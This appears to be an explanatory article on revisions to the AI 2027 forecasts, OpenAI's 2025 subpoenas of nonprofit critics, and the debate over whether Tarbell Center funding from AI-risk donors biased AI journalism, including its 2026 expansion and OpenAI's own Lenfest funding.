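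In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) objected to press accounts of a dramatic retreat and described their revisions as gradual. To reduce confusion, they also changed the default settings of their public forecasting model from Lifland's assumptions to Kokotajlo's. AI 2027's authors hold different views, so a reporter who writes that "the authors" now expect superintelligence in a certain year may be giving one person's estimate.

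Kokotajlo's own forecasts have stayed fairly near-term. In a September 2025 interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he argued that artificial general intelligence, or AI able to replace people at most cognitive tasks, could arrive by 2029. Early in 2026 his research group, the AI Futures Project, reported that coding agents had become far more useful and popular. It noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was earning revenue at an annual rate of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Revenue on that scale shows that programmers find the tool valuable, but is far from proof that it can do AI research unaided.

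In a more recent interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argued that superintelligence is only a few years away on current trends. He was promoting AI 2040: Plan A, a proposal to replace the race between developers with about a decade of slower, more open work. Unlike AI 2027, which was a forecast, it is a recommendation, so events can't prove it wrong in the same way.

The original forecast will soon face its main test. If mid-2027 passes without AI taking over its own research, the timetable will have failed, though a forecaster who gave that year only a 20% chance could fairly say that a miss was always likely. A late arrival would not settle whether superintelligence is dangerous. Skeptics were also invited to bet against the forecast, and the AI Futures Project reported that many accepted. A bet makes both sides agree in advance on what would count as being wrong, which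 is harder to do with a story about the end of the world.

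## The OpenAI subpoena story and the dispute over funding

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had served subpoenas on at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. OpenAI complained privately to the network because the reporter was a fellow paid by the Tarbell Center, and one of Tarbell's donors, FLI, appeared in the story. The complaint raised the question of whether money from people worried about AI had biased the reporter's work. Neither Semafor, which revealed the complaint, nor the Washington Examiner names the reporter, and Perlo's byline on the story is unconfirmed.

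### What OpenAI demanded

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, and a party to a lawsuit can send one to outsiders. OpenAI's subpoenas arose from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, filed in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In early August 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as Krietzberg reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025). Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had worked on SB 53, a California law that requires some AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

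Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode's support for Musk and its incompletely disclosed funding raised "legitimate questions". Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that he wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's commercial rivals. A month earlier, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, had said the aim was transparency about the groups' funders and whether they "hold direct equity stakes in competitors", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

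The nonprofits objected that OpenAI had asked for far more than that. Calvin said OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53, which legislators were still debating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money, but that OpenAI in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the company's restructuring. Kwon replied that subpoenas are a normal way to gather evidence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to align it with other standards.

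Kwon's reason explains the questions about donors and contact with Musk better than it explains the demand for letters about a bill. Such letters could conceivably reveal a hidden partner, and a company that suspects one has little reason to accept a denial. But some of OpenAI's grounds for suspicion were thin. It suspected that Musk was linked to CANI, another group critical of OpenAI, because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple behind the company said they had named it after the street, which used to be Tesla Street.

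Kwon also wrote that the Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued. Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old, which puts its founding around March 2024, the same year as the lawsuit. This doesn't disprove Kwon's claim about the timing, but the timing isn't evidence of funding. Johnston added that his group had criticized Musk's AI company more harshly than OpenAI.

Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI, where Joshua Achiam, then head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying Musk did not fund it. Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded since.

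The subpoenas harmed even groups that turned nothing over to OpenAI. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* that Johnston later said insurance brokers had refused to cover his nonprofit after news coverage of its part in the lawsuit. OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, a much larger institution. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that advocates saw the subpoenas as intimidation that could damage their credibility by suggesting ties to Musk.

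### The complaint and the disclosure

Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, credits NBC News with breaking the story, but parts of it were already public. The San Francisco Standard had reported in September on the subpoena to Encode and similar ones to at least two other groups. Fortune published Goldman's article on October 10. Landymore credits NBC with the total of at least seven groups, so NBC seems to have shown that a known practice was more widespread than readers had realized.

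According to Tani, OpenAI objected to "who paid for it," not to the reporting itself. Its representatives pointed out that FLI helped fund Tarbell, and NBC then "quietly appended" a disclosure of the connection. The Washington Examiner says only that NBC included a disclosure. Both accounts can be true, but the Examiner's could suggest that the disclosure was there from the start. If Tani is right, NBC added it only after OpenAI complained, so the story's first readers didn't see it.

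Neither Tani nor the Examiner reports any factual correction to the story. OpenAI had a strong reason to point out mistakes, and Kwon publicly defended the subpoenas without denying that the company had sent them. This is good evidence that the story's central fact was right. It is weaker evidence that the reporter gave OpenAI's explanation enough space or described the nonprofits fairly.

### Tarbell's donors

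The disclosure named one of Tarbell's smaller donors. Trace, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, lists about $26 million in gifts to Tarbell from 2022 to 2026.

| Donor | Recorded gifts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $23,100,930 | 88.9% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8.1% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2.3% |
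| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |

FLI's share would have been somewhat larger when NBC published the story, since the total includes later gifts. FLI also earmarked its money for a different program, Tarbell Grants, which pays established journalists to report on "current & future harms from AI", according to the grant page, Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025). The sum equals about 43% of the $350,000 Tarbell planned to distribute through the program in 2025. FLI paid for reporting on a subject it had chosen, but there is no record of it paying for NBC's fellow. The money could still have helped the fellowship indirectly by freeing other funds.

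Coefficient Giving, Tarbell's largest funder, presents a bigger conflict. It originally handled the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who is married to him. Moskovitz signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. According to Al-Sibai, in *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI*, he is also an investor in Anthropic, one of the main competitors of OpenAI, the company in the story. NBC's disclosure covered only FLI, according to Tani and the Examiner.

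Readers would have learned more from a note on every story by a fellow that named Tarbell and its main donor. Tarbell's own newsletter, Transformer, does something similar. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* identifies Coefficient Giving as its primary funder and links to a list of Tarbell's other donors.

### Whether the money biased the coverage

The critics start from facts that nobody seriously disputes: donors who worry about AI risk fund Tarbell, Tarbell pays reporters to cover AI, and FLI was both a donor and a subject of the NBC story. These facts establish a conflict of interest, because an outside interest could have swayed the reporter's judgment, whether or not it did. NBC therefore owed its readers a disclosure. Critics need more evidence to show that the money changed what the fellow wrote.

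The Examiner reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. However, it published no counts, did not say how it sorted the articles, and did not compare the fellows with other reporters. The placements had begun in September and the review appeared by early December, so it covered at most about three months of newsroom work.

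The most important missing evidence is a comparison with other AI reporters at the same outlets. Suppose 40% of the fellows' stories were about safety and regulation. If the figure for the other reporters was 38%, the funding probably made little difference. If it was only 15%, the critics would have a real finding, although editors might have caused the gap by giving such stories to the person who knew the subject best.

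The Examiner's examples of worrying themes include deepfakes, cheating with AI, chatbots that might encourage eating disorders, and the energy use of data centers. Any technology desk would cover these topics, which are far removed from human extinction. FLI's grant did cover present harms as well as future ones, so the overlap with donors' interests isn't meaningless, but a great deal of ordinary journalism would show the same overlap.

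The Examiner found some favorable stories but said the same fellows often wrote negative ones too. Its example was the fellow at the South China Morning Post, who reported on a Chinese company's gains from AI and, days later, on a study suggesting that flattering chatbots could harm mental health. A reporter who covers both the benefits and harms of a technology would have the same record.

Tarbell says in its defense that newsrooms control the work, and Crosson told Semafor there is a "strict firewall" between its funding and the fellows' stories. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC News, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company told Tani the same but would not discuss it on the record. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of TIME, said the funder has no involvement in coverage decisions. All of these people have an interest in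 defending the program, but neither Tani nor the Examiner gives an example of interference.

Even though a firewall can stop a donor from ordering a story, reporters may still guess what would please the people who pay them. Tarbell has funded some former fellows to stay at their newsrooms for another year, which gives fellows hoping for the same a reason to keep it happy. A firewall also doesn't change how fellows are selected, and Tarbell recruited its 2025 fellows partly for their concern about AI.

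Tarbell also has clear preferences about subjects. *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, by staff member sawyer (2025), describes the fellowship as building a community of journalists who will hold leading AI companies accountable and "investigate emerging risks". In September 2025, Tarbell argued in an appeal to donors that corporate lobbying "operates in shadows" and that investigations could expose the industry's influence on regulation. A month later, NBC's fellow published a story about OpenAI's legal pressure on nonprofits, at least one of which had worked on a bill to regulate AI. The program was thus producing the kind of work it had promised donors, though this doesn't suggest that Tarbell asked for the story.

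Bias in choosing subjects is therefore more plausible than errors in the stories. Crosson complained that OpenAI was attacking the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". That is a fair reply to anyone who calls the subpoena story false, but not to someone who thinks Tarbell's money leads to too much coverage of one kind of story.

The San Francisco Standard, Fortune and Puck also covered the subpoenas, so NBC didn't need a Tarbell fellow to find them newsworthy. This evidence is slightly weaker because the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism now lists Fortune and the Standard among its partner newsrooms, though neither was on its list of hosts for 2025.

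Tani, who is critical of the arrangement, writes that Tarbell fellows have produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops", including stories favorable to AI and stories critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The criticism of Anthropic is evidence against the idea that fellows protect Moskovitz's investment. It is weaker evidence against a bias toward safety concerns, because safety advocates also criticize Anthropic, as FLI's report cards show. Tani gives no numbers either, so his examples show that fellows can depart from what donors might want, but not how often they do.

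He still advised editors to "think twice" before taking reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view, given how little the public trusts the media. Semafor itself had hosted a Tarbell fellow in 2025 but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. An expert on ethics in nonprofit media declined Tani's request for an opinion because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

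Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile commentary, makes the broader accusation that organizations linked to Moskovitz fund the think tanks that draft AI rules, the groups that lobby for them, and now the journalists who cover both. The commentary goes too far in treating this as proof of a single agenda, but shared funding is still a problem for reporters. If one donor supports both a journalist and several of the experts the journalist quotes, readers may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

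### More money for AI journalism in 2026

Tarbell kept growing despite the dispute. In October 2026 it pledged $10 million for AI journalism by the end of 2027 and planned a fund to give grants directly to newsrooms and other reporting projects, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). A year earlier it had planned a pilot of only $500,000. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that the first grant, $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton.

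Direct grants raise a different risk from fellowships. A newsroom can lose a fellow and carry on much as before, but a show that relies on a large grant may depend on Tarbell to renew it. The news agency AP describes a safeguard for this kind of funding. It sets its own editorial priorities first, then looks for funders whose interests match, and reviews each foundation's commitment to editorial independence. Tarbell instead decides that AI needs more coverage, then offers money to newsrooms that will provide it.

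In September 2026, Tarbell returned all $28,650 it had raised through the funding site Manifund because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, a former executive convicted in the FTX cryptocurrency fraud. This shows that Tarbell will turn money down, but the sum was about 0.1% of its recorded funding, so it is weak evidence of what Tarbell would do if a major donor caused embarrassment.

OpenAI also pays for journalism programs. In September 2026 it committed another $10 million, half in cash and half in credits for its products, to AI fellowships run by the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local news. Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026) reports that OpenAI was funding the new round alone. The program helps newsrooms use AI in their businesses. Early projects included support for advertising sales at The Seattle Times and experiments with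 summaries at the Minnesota Star Tribune, according to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program* (2024).

Paying for a newsroom's business tools is less direct than paying the salary of a reporter who covers AI companies, but a newsroom that takes OpenAI's money and reports on OpenAI still has a conflict of interest and should disclose it to readers. The Seattle Times, now one of Tarbell's partner newsrooms, has ties to both sides of the dispute.
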